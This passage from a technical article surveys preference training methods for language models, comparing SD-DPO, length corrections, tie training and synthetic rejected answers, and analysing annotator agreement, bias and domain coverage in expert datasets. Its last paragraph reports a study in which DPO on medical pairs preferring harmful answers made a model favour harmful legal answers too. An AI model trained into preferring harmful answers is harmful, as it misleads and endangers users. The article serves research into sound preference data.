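The headline gain of 3 points comes from the best checkpoint of one run, selected by its score on the test questions. The three runs finished only 0.6 points above the starting model on average, and one finished below it. SamPO's single run ended half a point higher than that average. Yamamoto and Kawahara estimate that continued pretraining would need about forty times as many tokens to match SD-DPO, but that estimate also relies on the best checkpoint.

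Filtering out the style-only pairs and running ordinary DPO on the rest never gained more than 0.6 points, which supports the argument that dropping them isn't enough. The paper's test of removing only the reversal is less clear, because the two runs behind its reported fall from 59.2% to 55.8% used different learning rates. At the same rate, the fall was from 56.6% to 55.8%.

A larger doubt is that some of SD-DPO's gain may come from a change in style. If the style signal had stayed cancelled, the model's answers should have kept roughly their old length, but they grew from 28 words to 200 at the best checkpoint and 382 at the end, when 14% of them reached the length limit, mostly by repeating a sentence. The test prompt asks for reasoning before the answer, which the starting model usually skipped and the SD-DPO model supplied. Recalling the story first may have made the right option easier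 to find. Prompting the starting model to write out what it remembers would have tested this.

### Results on facts that change over time

AToKE, the second benchmark, tests whether a model can learn a new fact without losing the old one. For example, the footballer Brian Kidd played for Manchester United from 1967 to 1974 and then for Arsenal until 1976, and the model has to name the right club for the period in the question. The gold answers averaged three words. If the gold answer is "Arsenal F.C." and the model writes a full sentence naming Arsenal, DPO makes that sentence less likely even though it is true.

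| Model | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accuracy before DPO | After DPO | After SD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13% | 84.4% | 48.5% | 89.0% |
| Gemma4-E2B | 73% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 91.6% |

These results support the diagnosis much better than QuALITY does. Ordinary DPO badly damaged the two models whose rejected answers were mostly correct and hardly affected Gemma, whose rejected answers were mostly wrong. Gemma also provides the best evidence for the cancellation. Ordinary DPO shortened its answers from 10 words to 3 and didn't improve the model, even though about three quarters of its labels were factually right. With SD-DPO, its answers stayed at 10 words and its accuracy rose by 23 points.

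The gain was smallest for Qwen, at under 5 points, and its accuracy on dated questions about new facts fell from 90.1% to 87.0%. On most of the questions it newly got wrong, it gave the answer to a different question. Each model was trained only once on AToKE. The grader accepted any answer that contained the right fact and didn't contradict it, including nearly all of the 18% of Llama's SD-DPO answers that exceeded 1,000 words through repetition.

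### Correcting for length

Most other remedies address length alone. The simplest is to discard pairs whose answers differ too much in length. In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) discarded pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. That rule would probably have discarded most of QuALITY, where rejected answers were on average 2.2 to 3.5 times as long as chosen ones. It would also discard the ibuprofen pair, in which the pharmacist wrote 33 words and the model 20. Her extra words explain the danger, and the model needs to learn to include that explanation.

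Correcting the loss for length makes it possible to keep such pairs. DPO's margin adds up a log-ratio for every token, so a longer answer contributes more terms. Lu, Li and colleagues introduced SamPO in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024). It randomly samples as many tokens from each answer as the shorter one contains and adds up only their log-ratios. Lu and colleagues found that DPO could collapse on data where the chosen answers were the shorter ones, as they were in QuALITY. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reduces the influence of the extra tokens in a different way. In its experiments on Llama3-8B-Instruct, applying the correction to both answers worked better than applying it to either one alone.

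Equalising the number of terms doesn't keep the model's answers at a sensible length. After SamPO, the QuALITY model replied with only "Answer:" and a letter. Yamamoto and Kawahara suggest that once the loss no longer penalised long answers in proportion to their length, it simply favoured the short gold format, though they didn't test this. Length can also mislead in the other direction, since longer answers won more often in the Islamic-ethics test. A length correction doesn't remove differences in tone, layout or vocabulary.

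### Random labels for equally good answers

Tie training targets all such differences at once. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) identifies two ways in which DPO learns a feature unrelated to quality. If the feature is more common in the chosen answers, the model learns it from the first step. If the feature varies together with real quality, the model credits it with some of that quality. More data of the same kind doesn't help in either case, because it contains the same pattern.

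Their remedy is to add pairs of equally good answers that differ in style and to choose the winner at random. Each answer is equally likely to be labelled the winner, as at the stopping point of self-play training, so the average loss is lowest when the model favours neither. Training on these ties therefore weakens a preference for length without affecting the preference for quality, because the tied answers don't differ in quality.

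For a simplified model that weighs up a fixed set of features, Moya and colleagues prove a limit on how much of the unwanted weight remains:

$$\frac{\text{style weight with ties}}{\text{style weight without ties}} \le \frac{\alpha\lambda}{\alpha\lambda + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

Here α is the share of ordinary pairs, and λ and σ² are the average squared style differences in the ordinary pairs and in the ties. If a quarter of the pairs are ties and their average squared style difference is five times as large, at most 0.75/(0.75 + 1.25), or 38%, of the weight remains. Ties whose answers differ strongly in style are therefore the most useful.

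They tested the idea by training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to choose between two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined the better hotel, but in the training data, features such as lobby size almost always pointed to the same hotel. Ordinary DPO reached 92% accuracy on similar data and 64% when the researchers reversed the correlation. Adding ties kept accuracy at 92% on similar data and raised it to 87% on the reversed data.

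The choice of ties makes a large difference. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) first train a model on the ordinary pairs, then pick the ties on which it has the strongest preference, since it learns nothing from ties on which it is already indifferent. In their version of the hotel task, 500 ties selected this way gave 92.1% accuracy on reversed data, against 74.6% for 500 random ones. On a task with answers to unsafe requests, where the false signal was the number of emojis, the scores were 68.4% for selected ties and 59.3% for random ones.

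All these experiments used artificial features that the researchers could change without affecting quality. This is rarely possible with real answers, so someone has to judge which ones are equally good. The post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* acknowledges that tie training can't correct for anything that misleads the most careful judge available. But near-ties work almost as well as exact ties, and expert datasets may already contain many ties. The style-only pairs that Yamamoto and Kawahara's judge found are ties, and so are pairs whose answers two specialists consider equally good.

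Random labels shrink the style signal without removing it, but unlike reversed labels, they don't require the style difference to be the same in every pair. They also do less harm when the judge is wrong. If it mistakes the ibuprofen pair for a tie, a random label favours the dangerous answer half the time, whereas a reversed label always does. Random labels therefore look safer for data from several experts. Yamamoto and Kawahara did not try random labels on their style-only pairs, so nobody has compared the two methods directly.

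### Rejected answers with chosen faults

Another approach is to generate a rejected answer that is worse in a known way. Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *SALUTE*, did this for a language model specialised in defence. They started with 20,000 question-and-answer examples based on US military documents and defence news. The chosen answers were the ones in these examples, which a model had written from retrieved sources. Using the source passage and the chosen answer, Qwen3-30B then wrote a fluent but worse answer to each question to serve as the rejected one. The faults included incompleteness, overgeneralisation, weak support from the source and subtle confusion of military concepts.

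About 19,000 defence pairs remained after filtering, and Park and colleagues mixed them with 273,000 general ones. The defence pairs made up less than 7% of the DPO data, so the finished model's performance is weak evidence about whether the invented faults helped.

With invented faults, the label is nearly always right, because one answer is a deliberately damaged counterpart of the other. Giving the writing model the good answer can also help it match that answer's style. But some faults also change the style. An incomplete answer is usually shorter than a complete one, so if incompleteness is common among the faults, DPO can again train the model to prefer longer answers.

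Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, also begin with a chosen fault, but they look for it in answers that models gave without being asked to fail. They choose a criterion, such as a medical fact the answer must get right or a provision of Chinese law, and have a model write questions where that criterion should matter. Several models produce 20 answers to each question. One judge scores every answer from 1 to 10 on the criterion, and another scores overall quality without seeing the criterion. A question stays in the dataset only if the answers that meet the criterion also score moderately higher on overall quality.

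To choose pairs, the method compares the gap on the criterion, Δ<sub>A</sub>, with the gap in overall quality, Δ<sub>B</sub>:

$$\text{attribution ratio} = \frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)}$$

The method discards pairs with a ratio below 0.6. In one of the paper's medical pairs, a patient worried about muscle damage asks for a safe drug to lower her triglycerides. The chosen answer recommends omega-3 fatty acids, and the rejected one recommends fenofibrate, which can damage muscle. The criterion judge scored them 9 and 1, a gap of 8. The general judge, which scored without the criterion, gave them 8 and 6, a gap of 2, so the fluent but wrong answer still got a respectable score. The ratio is 1, and the method keeps the pair. If the criterion gap had been 2 and the general gap 5, the ratio would have been 0.4, and the method would have dropped the pair because something other than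 the criterion explained most of the difference.

Two answers with a ratio of 1 can still differ on more than the criterion. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks for several ways to say thank you. The chosen answer gives about ten and the rejected one gives five. The ratio is again 1, but the chosen answer is about twice as long, so the pair could still teach the model to write more.

DPO on 6,158 legal pairs raised Qwen3-8B's score on PLawBench, a test of Chinese legal practice, from 41.3 to 47.9. Pairs drawn at random from the same pool of answers lowered it to 33.4. The score was still 46.2 without the two style checks, the attribution ratio and the test of questions, so most of the improvement didn't depend on them. In medicine, about 2,000 pairs raised the HealthBench score from 41.5 to 45.3, roughly what 35,000 human-labelled general pairs achieved. Each figure comes from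 a single training run. Wang and colleagues put the cost of the medical data at $1,600 to $1,900, a little under a dollar a pair. That covered nearly 900,000 sampled answers and 5.4 million calls to the judges.

### Do invented faults resemble real ones?

Park and colleagues asked a larger model to make mistakes, which may differ from the mistakes their own 8-billion-parameter model makes. A model told to write a flawed reply to the warfarin question might leave out the dose or cite no source. The base model instead ignored the warfarin, and training against the invented mistakes would do little to correct that.

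The faults that Wang and colleagues collected are more realistic, because they come from real attempts to answer well. Their cost estimate uses Qwen3-8B's price for the sampled answers, so at least some of the faults probably came from one of the models they trained. But a fault still counts only if it falls under one of the criteria, so a common error that none of them mentions gets into the data only by accident. SD-DPO avoids this problem because every rejected answer is the model's own. However, for two of its three AToKE models and for the QuALITY model, at most a third of those answers contained a factual error.

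Rejected answers with unrealistic errors may still be useful. In Cai and colleagues' programming tests, failed programs written for other problems still gave most of the benefit. Kim and colleagues also saw a gain on medical images when they used invented errors, such as "left" for "right". Neither result shows that training removed the model's existing errors, which is what a clinic or a court would care about.

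Before generating thousands of pairs, an expert team could check whether the faults it plans to invent match the base model's real ones. A specialist would mark the faults in a hundred of the base model's answers and count how many are of a type on the team's list. The team could then train one copy of the model on invented faults and another on the same number of real ones, and have the specialist check both copies' answers for the original faults.

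## Annotation protocols and annotator bias compared

Sorting pairs into factual errors, ties and differences of style works only if someone can reliably tell the two answers apart. The projects described so far did this in very different ways, and this section adds four more for comparison. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians relabel each of 7,034 medical pairs from public chat data. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 pairs, using specialist annotators for science, code and languages other than English. In *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech (2025) recorded the preferences of teaching assistants as they graded a university probability course. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes medical and legal tests that experts wrote for its Alice AI assistant.

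| Project | Prompts | Chosen or reference answer | Who set the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| NADA (Islamic ethics) | Scholars, keeping questions that models failed | Mostly scholars | One scholar, with team review |
| Medical triage | Patients' messages | A physician's decision | The same physician |
| Style-debiased DPO | Questions about documents | A language model | A judge model |
| Teaching feedback | Students' coursework | A model or a teaching assistant | One assistant per problem |
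| ClinAlign | Chatbot users | Models | Majority of three physicians |
| HelpSteer3 | Chatbot users | Models | Average of the three closest scores, from three to five annotators |
| GDPval (a test) | Professionals | A professional or a model | Three other professionals |
| Alice AI (a test) | Experts, starting from models' errors | An expert | A second expert, plus a third if the two disagree |

| Project | Blinding | Ties and two bad answers | Agreement |
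|---|---|---|---|
| NADA | Answers in random order | No pair from two satisfactory answers; experts replace bad ones | Kappa 0.14 in the test, no figure for training labels |
| Medical triage | Not relevant | Team removed ambiguous messages | Unknown, with one judge |
| Style-debiased DPO | Judge knows which answer is gold | Ties get a reversed label | Judge found factual differences in 11% or 33% of pairs, depending on what it saw |
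| Teaching feedback | Impossible for the assistant's own text | Assistant edits or rewrites | Unknown, with one judge |
| ClinAlign | Not described | No such option described | 55% unanimous, reported kappa 0.47 |
| HelpSteer3 | Answers numbered 1 and 2 | Ties left out of reward-model training; pair dropped if anyone finds neither answer valid | Weighted kappa 0.89 after filtering |
| GDPval | Authors hidden | Ties recorded | 71% |
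| Alice AI | Second expert doesn't see the first answer | Third expert can revise the question | Review corrected about 20% of items |

How a protocol handles two bad answers matters most where errors are dangerous. If both answers tell a patient on warfarin to take ibuprofen, a physician who has to choose one will probably pick the more polite answer, and the model then learns from that pair to give bad advice politely. In a blind test by Woodrow and colleagues, evaluators could reject both answers and did so for 3% of pairs.

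### What 55% unanimity means

The three physicians in ClinAlign agreed unanimously on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest. Three people tossing coins would be unanimous 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are unanimous. When all three agree, any two of them agree. When they split, only one of the three possible pairings does. The chance that two physicians gave the same label is therefore

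$$0.552 + \frac{0.448}{3} \approx 0.70$$

If physicians chose each side equally often, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be about 0.40. Favouring one side would raise chance agreement and lower kappa, so about 0.40 is the highest kappa possible with two options. Lyu and colleagues report 0.47. A third option, such as a tie, chosen about 7% of the time would explain the difference, but they don't mention one.

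Very different datasets could produce the same 55.2% rate of agreement among all three physicians. If every pair has a right answer and each physician independently finds it with probability a, all three agree with probability a³ + (1 − a)³, which is 0.552 when a is about 0.82. If physicians instead always agree on the clear pairs and choose at random on the rest, about 40% of the pairs need to be clear, because all three will also agree by chance on a quarter of the rest.

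| | Each physician is right 82% of the time | 40% clear pairs, 60% toss-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 91% right | Arbitrary on 60% of pairs |
| Unanimous pairs | 99% right | 27% are toss-ups |
| A fourth physician agrees with a two-to-one majority | 70% of the time | 50% of the time |

A fourth physician could follow up on the last row by labeling just 200 of the split pairs, which would be enough to distinguish 70% from 50%. If the result were close to 50%, the split pairs would be better used as ties than as preferences.

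Physicians matched the original users' labels on only 60% to 64% of pairs, which Lyu and colleagues attribute to systematic differences between clinical and lay preferences. But two physicians disagree with each other on 30% of pairs, so these differences account for only 6 to 10 points of the 36% to 40% mismatch.

### Kappa measured after filtering

HelpSteer3's weighted kappa of 0.89 and the 0.47 reported for ClinAlign measure different things. HelpSteer3's annotators scored each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Wang and colleagues kept the three closest scores for each pair, dropped the pair if those scores differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged them. If five annotators gave 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3, the final label would be 2 and would not reflect the two annotators who preferred the first answer.

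Weighted kappa penalises disagreements by the square of their size:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference between raters}}{\text{average squared difference expected by chance}}$$

The filter alone can produce a high weighted kappa. If five annotators scored every pair by rolling a die, the three closest scores would always pass the two-point limit, and their kappa would be nearly 0.9. With three annotators, it would be about 0.83 on the 28% of pairs that passed. HelpSteer3's labels are clearly not random, since a reward model trained on them scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, about 10 points above the best earlier result. But the published kappa gives almost no evidence of how often annotators agreed before filtering. ClinAlign took some of its pairs from HelpSteer3, so its physicians probably disagreed on pairs that had passed this filter.

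Weighted kappa can also be high when raters often give different scores. In *MentalHospital*, crowd workers rating psychiatric consultations reached a weighted kappa of 0.904 against specialists, although they gave exactly the same score only 62.5% of the time. Their average error was 0.375 points, so the scores that differed must have differed by one point. Such a difference hardly matters on a five-point quality scale, but the small step from −1 to 1 on HelpSteer3's scale reverses the preference.

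### Separating error, disagreement and bias

A low kappa can mean that experts make mistakes, that a question has more than one good answer, or that some judges favour a feature that shouldn't count, and each explanation needs its own test.

A second look tends to reveal mistakes, so a builder can show experts some of their earlier pairs again without telling them, or have a colleague answer independently. Yandex used the second method. Experts turned errors collected from several models into questions with unambiguous answers. A second expert answered each question without seeing the author's answer, and a third reviewed any disagreement and revised the question or answer where needed. This corrected about 20% of the initial annotations, often by resolving an ambiguity or adding a missing condition. The real share of faulty items may be higher, because the third expert doesn't review items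 on which the first two agree due to a shared misconception.

Published expert material contains faults too. OpenAI's HealthBench has 48,562 grading criteria from 262 physicians, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). When clinicians reviewed a Japanese adaptation for *JHealthBench-L* (2026), they flagged 67 items and traced the problems in about a third of them to the original criteria. One set of criteria rewarded an answer about cancer screening for listing tests for other conditions, but also penalised it for straying from the question.

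A legitimate disagreement should persist after both experts have all the relevant facts and have read each other's reasons. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) suggests that missing facts cause some of the disagreement. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a case had gaps that more information could fill, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. At that ratio, if physicians disagreed on 20% of complete cases, they would disagree on 39% of incomplete ones. Adding the patient's age or kidney function to a prompt is therefore an easy way to reduce disagreement, but most of it would remain, since these gaps explained only about 3% of the variation.

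Bias pushes judgments in one direction. A builder can look for it by changing only the suspect feature, for instance by shortening an answer without removing any facts, or by comparing two groups of judges on the same items. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd workers with experts and found a median weighted kappa of 0.33 between them, with the crowd rating messages as more empathic. The paper suggests that crowd workers judged what the writer seemed to intend, while experts judged what the message expressed. Adding more crowd workers would make the average rating steadier but no closer to the experts'.

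### Agreement is not accuracy

Comparing experts only with one another won't reveal a bias they all share. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, illustrate this with 5,105 HealthBench items on whether an answer was free of factual errors. Two clinicians and GPT-4.1 labelled each item. The clinicians agreed with each other on 75% of the items, but they said "yes" so often that kappa is only 0.26. Because the question was factual, different values can't easily explain their disagreement.

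HealthBench's developers concluded that GPT-4.1 agrees with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with one another. Kaul and Khurshid show that the same labels are equally compatible with GPT-4.1 being right every time and the clinicians 78.5% of the time, or with GPT-4.1 being right 66.2% of the time and the clinicians 87.6%. Only evidence from outside the group of judges could show which is closer to the truth.

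Kaul and Khurshid used a language model, with manual checks, to compare the criteria in HealthBench Professional with clinical guidelines and similar authoritative documents.

| Result | Clinical criteria |
|---|---|
| Supported | 881 |
| Not covered | 67 |
| Contradicted | 28 |
| No consensus among sources | 9 |
| Total | 985 |

The supported share is 89% by these counts, while the paper's main text gives about 86%. Fewer than 3% of the criteria contradict the documents, which suggests that the physicians made few errors by that standard. But Kaul and Khurshid see the high level of support as a problem. Doctors follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time, so experts asked to write criteria may defer to documents and leave out what they have learned from treating patients. Guidelines can also be out of date, so a contradiction is a good reason to recheck a criterion but doesn't prove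 it wrong.

### How bias gets in

The choice of experts limits what a dataset can contain. NADA's judges had also shaped its framework, and the check for favouritism compared them only with one another. A wider panel would at least show where experts differ. For *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, four to six experts answered each question without seeing one another's answers. Doing the same for a sample of prompts would show a dataset builder which ones have several reasonable answers.

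When only one person labels the data, their personal taste can't be separated from the standard of quality. In the teaching study, one assistant graded each problem, so a preference for one model's feedback could reflect the assistant, the problem or the model. Woodrow and colleagues therefore ran a blind test with ten evaluators. They preferred the trained model's feedback to GPT-4o's by 56.8% to 40.2%, so the model had evidently learned more than individual quirks. But all ten were current or former staff of the same course, so the test doesn't show whether teachers elsewhere would agree.

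Experts who start from a model's draft may keep its structure and omissions, an effect called anchoring. In the teaching study, assistants saw two drafts and could select one, edit it or write their own feedback. They wrote their own 49% to 71% of the time in the four rounds without technical faults, so they often used neither draft. Any feedback they edited or wrote became the chosen answer in two pairs, one against each draft. If an edited version keeps an omission from the draft, both answers in that pair share it, so training on the pair does not correct it.

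ClinAlign used drafts at a later stage, when GPT-5.1 was given the physicians' majority preference and drafted criteria to justify it. One physician suggested revisions and a second audited them. If they did not both agree, the draft went through another round. About 75% of the sets of criteria passed in the first round, which could mean that the drafts were good or that the physicians accepted too much. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 51.0% on HealthBench when trained with the revised criteria and 46.9% when trained with the raw drafts. On a separate test of medical safety and ethics, the model trained with the raw drafts did better, scoring 85.3% compared with 81.7%.

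None of these comparisons measures anchoring directly. In *JHealthBench-L*, physicians traced about eighteen of the 67 flagged items to the localization draft, which had kept foreign assumptions or added requirements. Reviewers can therefore catch a draft's faults, but the count excludes any they missed. A direct test would have experts list the points a good answer needs before they see the draft, on a random half of the prompts. If those lists contained important points that were missing from the other half's edited answers, the difference would measure how much anchoring leads experts to leave out.

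Annotators may also use language models without saying so. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 had noticed model-written ones. The paper also cites earlier estimates that 30% to 40% of crowd workers use models to produce text, and that 34% of participants on one platform admitted doing so for open-ended questions. These figures may not apply to physicians or scholars, but experts have access to the same tools.

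A label based on authorship is meaningless when an expert uses a language model without disclosing it. If a pharmacist pastes the ibuprofen question into a chatbot and submits the reply, training treats a model's text as an expert's. If the same chatbot also supplied the rejected answer, the label is arbitrary. HelpSteer3 banned language-model tools, but a ban is hard to enforce. The surveyed researchers most often mentioned an AI-like style and unusually fast work as signs of model use, but neither is proof. Of the 44 who had noticed model-written answers, nine had workers who volunteered that they had used a tool, and six kept such answers in their data without marking them. NADA allows model text and records where it came from, which at least lets a builder compare human-written and model-written answers.

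Payment per item rewards speed. Sencar and colleagues paid their scholars this way but did not measure the effect. Two of the fastest ways to produce another paid sample are to adopt a model's answer unchanged and to reword an earlier question. Team 2 did both more than the other teams. Models wrote nearly half of its answers. Its prompts had a median similarity of 0.72 to their nearest neighbours, compared with 0.47 for each of the other teams, because it had asked some questions in several forms. But Team 1 worked under the same terms and adopted almost no model answers verbatim, so pay can't fully explain the difference. Reworded questions can also be useful training data.

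Hourly pay removes the direct reward for rushing but doesn't guarantee enough time. ClinAlign's physicians were paid $24 an hour for 632 hours of work, or 5.4 minutes per pair. Even if the 632 hours exclude the three relabellings, each review or audit took about two minutes on average. GDPval's graders typically spent over an hour on each comparison.

A preference for length usually comes from the judges. Longer answers won more often in the NADA test. Expert answers in *WHBench* averaged 94 words, while typical model answers are 200 to 500 words long, so a judge who prefers length would tend to reject the expert's answer. Labelling by authorship would instead teach the model to be brief. Some judges favour concise answers, however. When Woodrow and colleagues' evaluators chose GPT-4o's feedback, they praised it as concise and clear and found the trained model's feedback sometimes too wordy.

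### Ways to combine judgments

Majority voting reduces independent mistakes. If each physician is right 82% of the time, a vote of three is right 91% of the time. Voting doesn't correct a bias they share, and it records a two-to-one split as if it were unanimous. When the first two judges agree, the third can't change the outcome, so ClinAlign could have gotten the same labels from an average of 2.3 judgments per pair. But it then couldn't have reported how often all three agreed or found out which pairs were close.

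In adjudication, a further expert resolves disagreements and can correct the question as well as choose between answers. This makes it the best choice when most disagreements come from errors or missing facts, as they often did in Yandex's tests. When a question has several legitimate answers, however, adjudication replaces two opinions with a third person's. It also works best for short, definite answers. Two long, sound answers to a legal question may differ in nearly every sentence, so the adjudicator must decide which differences matter.

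Excluding disputed items produces the cleanest labels and the highest kappa. In ClinAlign, it would have removed 3,151 pairs, and if most of the disagreement came from pairs with no clear winner, more than a quarter of the remaining pairs would still have arbitrary labels. Exclusion also removes questions that have several plausible interpretations, as it did with NADA.

Keeping every judgment preserves the size of the majority. A pair with a two-to-one vote appears in the training data three times, twice with one label and once with the other. The DPO loss for that pair is lowest when the model gives the majority's answer a two-thirds chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a scaled margin of ln 2, or about 0.69. However, careless votes count as much as considered ones, and the training data doesn't distinguish disagreement over an ambiguous question from disagreement between two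 schools of law.

If a dataset records each judge's identity, vote and reason, its builders or users can decide later whether to take the majority vote, drop split votes or send them to an adjudicator. HelpSteer3's annotators wrote a sentence or two to justify each score, which would help an adjudicator tell a mistake from a difference of opinion. Users can't recover the minority's votes if a project publishes only majority labels.

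## Gaps in domain coverage

A dataset can have a reliable label on every pair and still leave out much of its field. It may lack some of the field's topics, the questions people really ask, or the range of good answers to each question.

Suppose a team builds preference pairs about medicines. One exam-style question per drug class would cover the topics but not what patients ask, such as whether one missed pill matters. Questions from a pharmacy's chat service would cover what its customers ask but could miss chemotherapy drugs that only hospitals dispense. In both cases, a single answer per question leaves out the equally safe alternative that another pharmacist would have suggested.

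The best answer can also depend on how someone asks. *RMGAP* (2026), a test for reward models, has 1,097 items, each with four answers in different styles. Each answer is the preferred one for its own set of three prompt wordings. A dataset with one wording and one chosen answer for each question covers only a small part of this variation.

### How gaps arise

Experts write about what they know. In NADA, only one of the three teams wrote much about the Prophet's life. The test prompts also resembled what their writers' own teams had covered. For 48 of the 50 test prompts by Team 1's lead and 47 of those by Team 2's lead, most of the ten nearest training prompts came from the lead's own team. A test written by the same people as the training data is unlikely to reveal a subject they all overlook.

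Selecting prompts that models fail on, as Sencar and colleagues did, skews a dataset further. Suppose each of their three models independently fails on 10% of questions about fasting and 50% of questions about inheritance. Keeping every prompt that at least one model fails on would retain 27% of the fasting questions and 88% of the inheritance questions. Experts can then focus on known weaknesses, but these are specific to particular models at a particular time. The dataset also has few examples of what the model should keep doing.

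Dropping disputed cases removes questions on which experts disagree. The NADA team dropped cases when reviewers couldn't agree, and Savage and colleagues removed ambiguous messages from their triage data. Lyu and colleagues kept the medical pairs on which physicians split two to one, so ClinAlign contains those questions.

Preference datasets often use one chosen answer to represent several acceptable ones, as NADA does for almost 96% of its prompts. Experts had judged all of NADA's rejected answers unacceptable, so its pairs at least don't directly train the model against the missing good answers, as pairs labeled by who wrote each answer can.

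A dataset can be translated into a second language instead of collecting new data in that language. In NADA, translation doubled the amount of text without adding any questions. A Muslim in Cairo may have questions about Egyptian banks or family courts that never occur to one in London, and a translated dataset has the same gaps in both languages.

### The chance of missing a type of question

NADA has 79 prompts on economics and finance. Suppose questions about pensions make up 1% of what people ask in that field. If the 79 prompts were a random sample, each would have a 99% chance of being about something else, and the chance that none concerned pensions would be

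$$0.99^{79} \approx 0.45$$

If the field consisted of 100 equally common types of question, the sample would miss about 45 of them. Reducing the chance of missing any given type to 5% would take 299 prompts.

Experts working from a list could cover 79 of the 100 types with 79 prompts, many more than a random sample would, and could include rare questions where a wrong answer is dangerous. But they can also do worse than a random sample. If nobody on the team thinks of pensions, writing more prompts won't fill that gap. If the 79 prompts are rewordings of 40 randomly sampled questions, the chance of missing pensions rises to 67%.

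Selection by failure can push the chance either way. It multiplies a type's share by its failure rate divided by the average failure rate, where failure means that at least one model's answer is unacceptable. With an average of 30%, the results for a type that makes up 1% of the field are:

| Failure rate on this type | Share of selected prompts | Chance that 79 prompts miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 9% |
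| 30% | 1% | 45% |
| 6% | 0.2% | 85% |

A few prompts of a given type may not be enough to teach a model to answer that type well. In a pilot study, Lyu and colleagues split the 5,000 HealthBench questions at random and ran SFT on model-written answers to 3,000 of them. The model's score on those 3,000 rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on the other 2,000 showed no lasting gain.

### Performance outside the covered area

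A model trained with DPO can score any answer using the reward from DPO's derivation, β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>). *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares this implicit reward with an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs. On test pairs from the training source, the ordinary reward model was more accurate in 52% of experiments, so the two were about equal. On pairs from other sources, it was more accurate in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most. The implicit reward fell behind when the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles, and when the prompts stayed the same but a different model wrote the answers.

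In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) later tested changes of subject separately from changes of wording. They trained both kinds of reward on UltraFeedback, starting from six small models. The table shows how often each kind ranked a pair correctly.

| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | DPO's implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
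| Same source, answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit reward did better on new subjects and worse on new wording. In a smaller experiment with four hand-written answers expressing agreement and four expressing disagreement, it ranked paraphrases correctly only 2% of the time, while the ordinary reward model always ranked them correctly. Chance would give 50%, so training had made the implicit reward score the wrong paraphrases higher. This happens because DPO acts on particular tokens. Synonyms are likely alternatives at the same point in a sentence, so raising the probability of one can lower the probability of another.

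For DPO, having only one chosen answer per question may be a more serious gap than a missing topic. But ranking answers is a different task from writing them, and the advantage on new subjects did not hold for every subject. After training on mathematics, both kinds of reward were close to chance on chat and code.

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts. They then used a judge model to compare its summaries of posts and of news articles with human-written ones. GRPO in the table is a form of reinforcement learning with a reward model.

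| Training on Reddit data | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |

The DPO and GRPO models that Karouzos and colleagues tested did about equally well on news. DPO's win rate was 32 points lower on news than on Reddit posts, while GRPO's was only 4 points lower because GRPO had improved less on Reddit posts. They conclude from these gaps that DPO specialises too much in its training domain, but training DPO on Reddit posts still raised its win rate on news by 22 points.

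A general judge can also hide a gap in domain coverage. A model trained with DPO on engineering questions won 61.5% of comparisons on cooking questions, the same as on engineering. When the researchers told the judge to penalise answers written in the style of the wrong field, the model's win rate on cooking questions fell to 57.6%. For example, when asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the model discussed smoke and the risk of an oven fire.

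Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?*, found that training on exam questions from one medical specialty improved scores in all the others. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 65.5% before training, between 69.3% and 72.8% after SFT on any one of six specialties, and 75.1% after SFT on all six together, though that also used far more data. Training on neurology and training on cardiology gave nearly the same cardiology score, 69.9% and 69.3%, a difference too small to be meaningful with about 80 cardiology questions in the test. The overlap in clinical terms between specialties was only half the overlap within them, so Yan, Wu and colleagues suggest that SFT mainly shifted the model towards medicine in general rather than teaching it new facts.

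Training in one field can also help or harm a model's performance in others. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) reports that training with rewards for medical tasks raised the score on a hard test of finance and law from 0.189 to 0.255. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), DPO on 1,000 medical pairs that preferred harmful answers raised the share of legal pairs in which Llama-3.1-8B favoured the harmful answer from 15% to 70%. Wrong labels in a covered specialty can therefore do harm in fields where the dataset has no examples.

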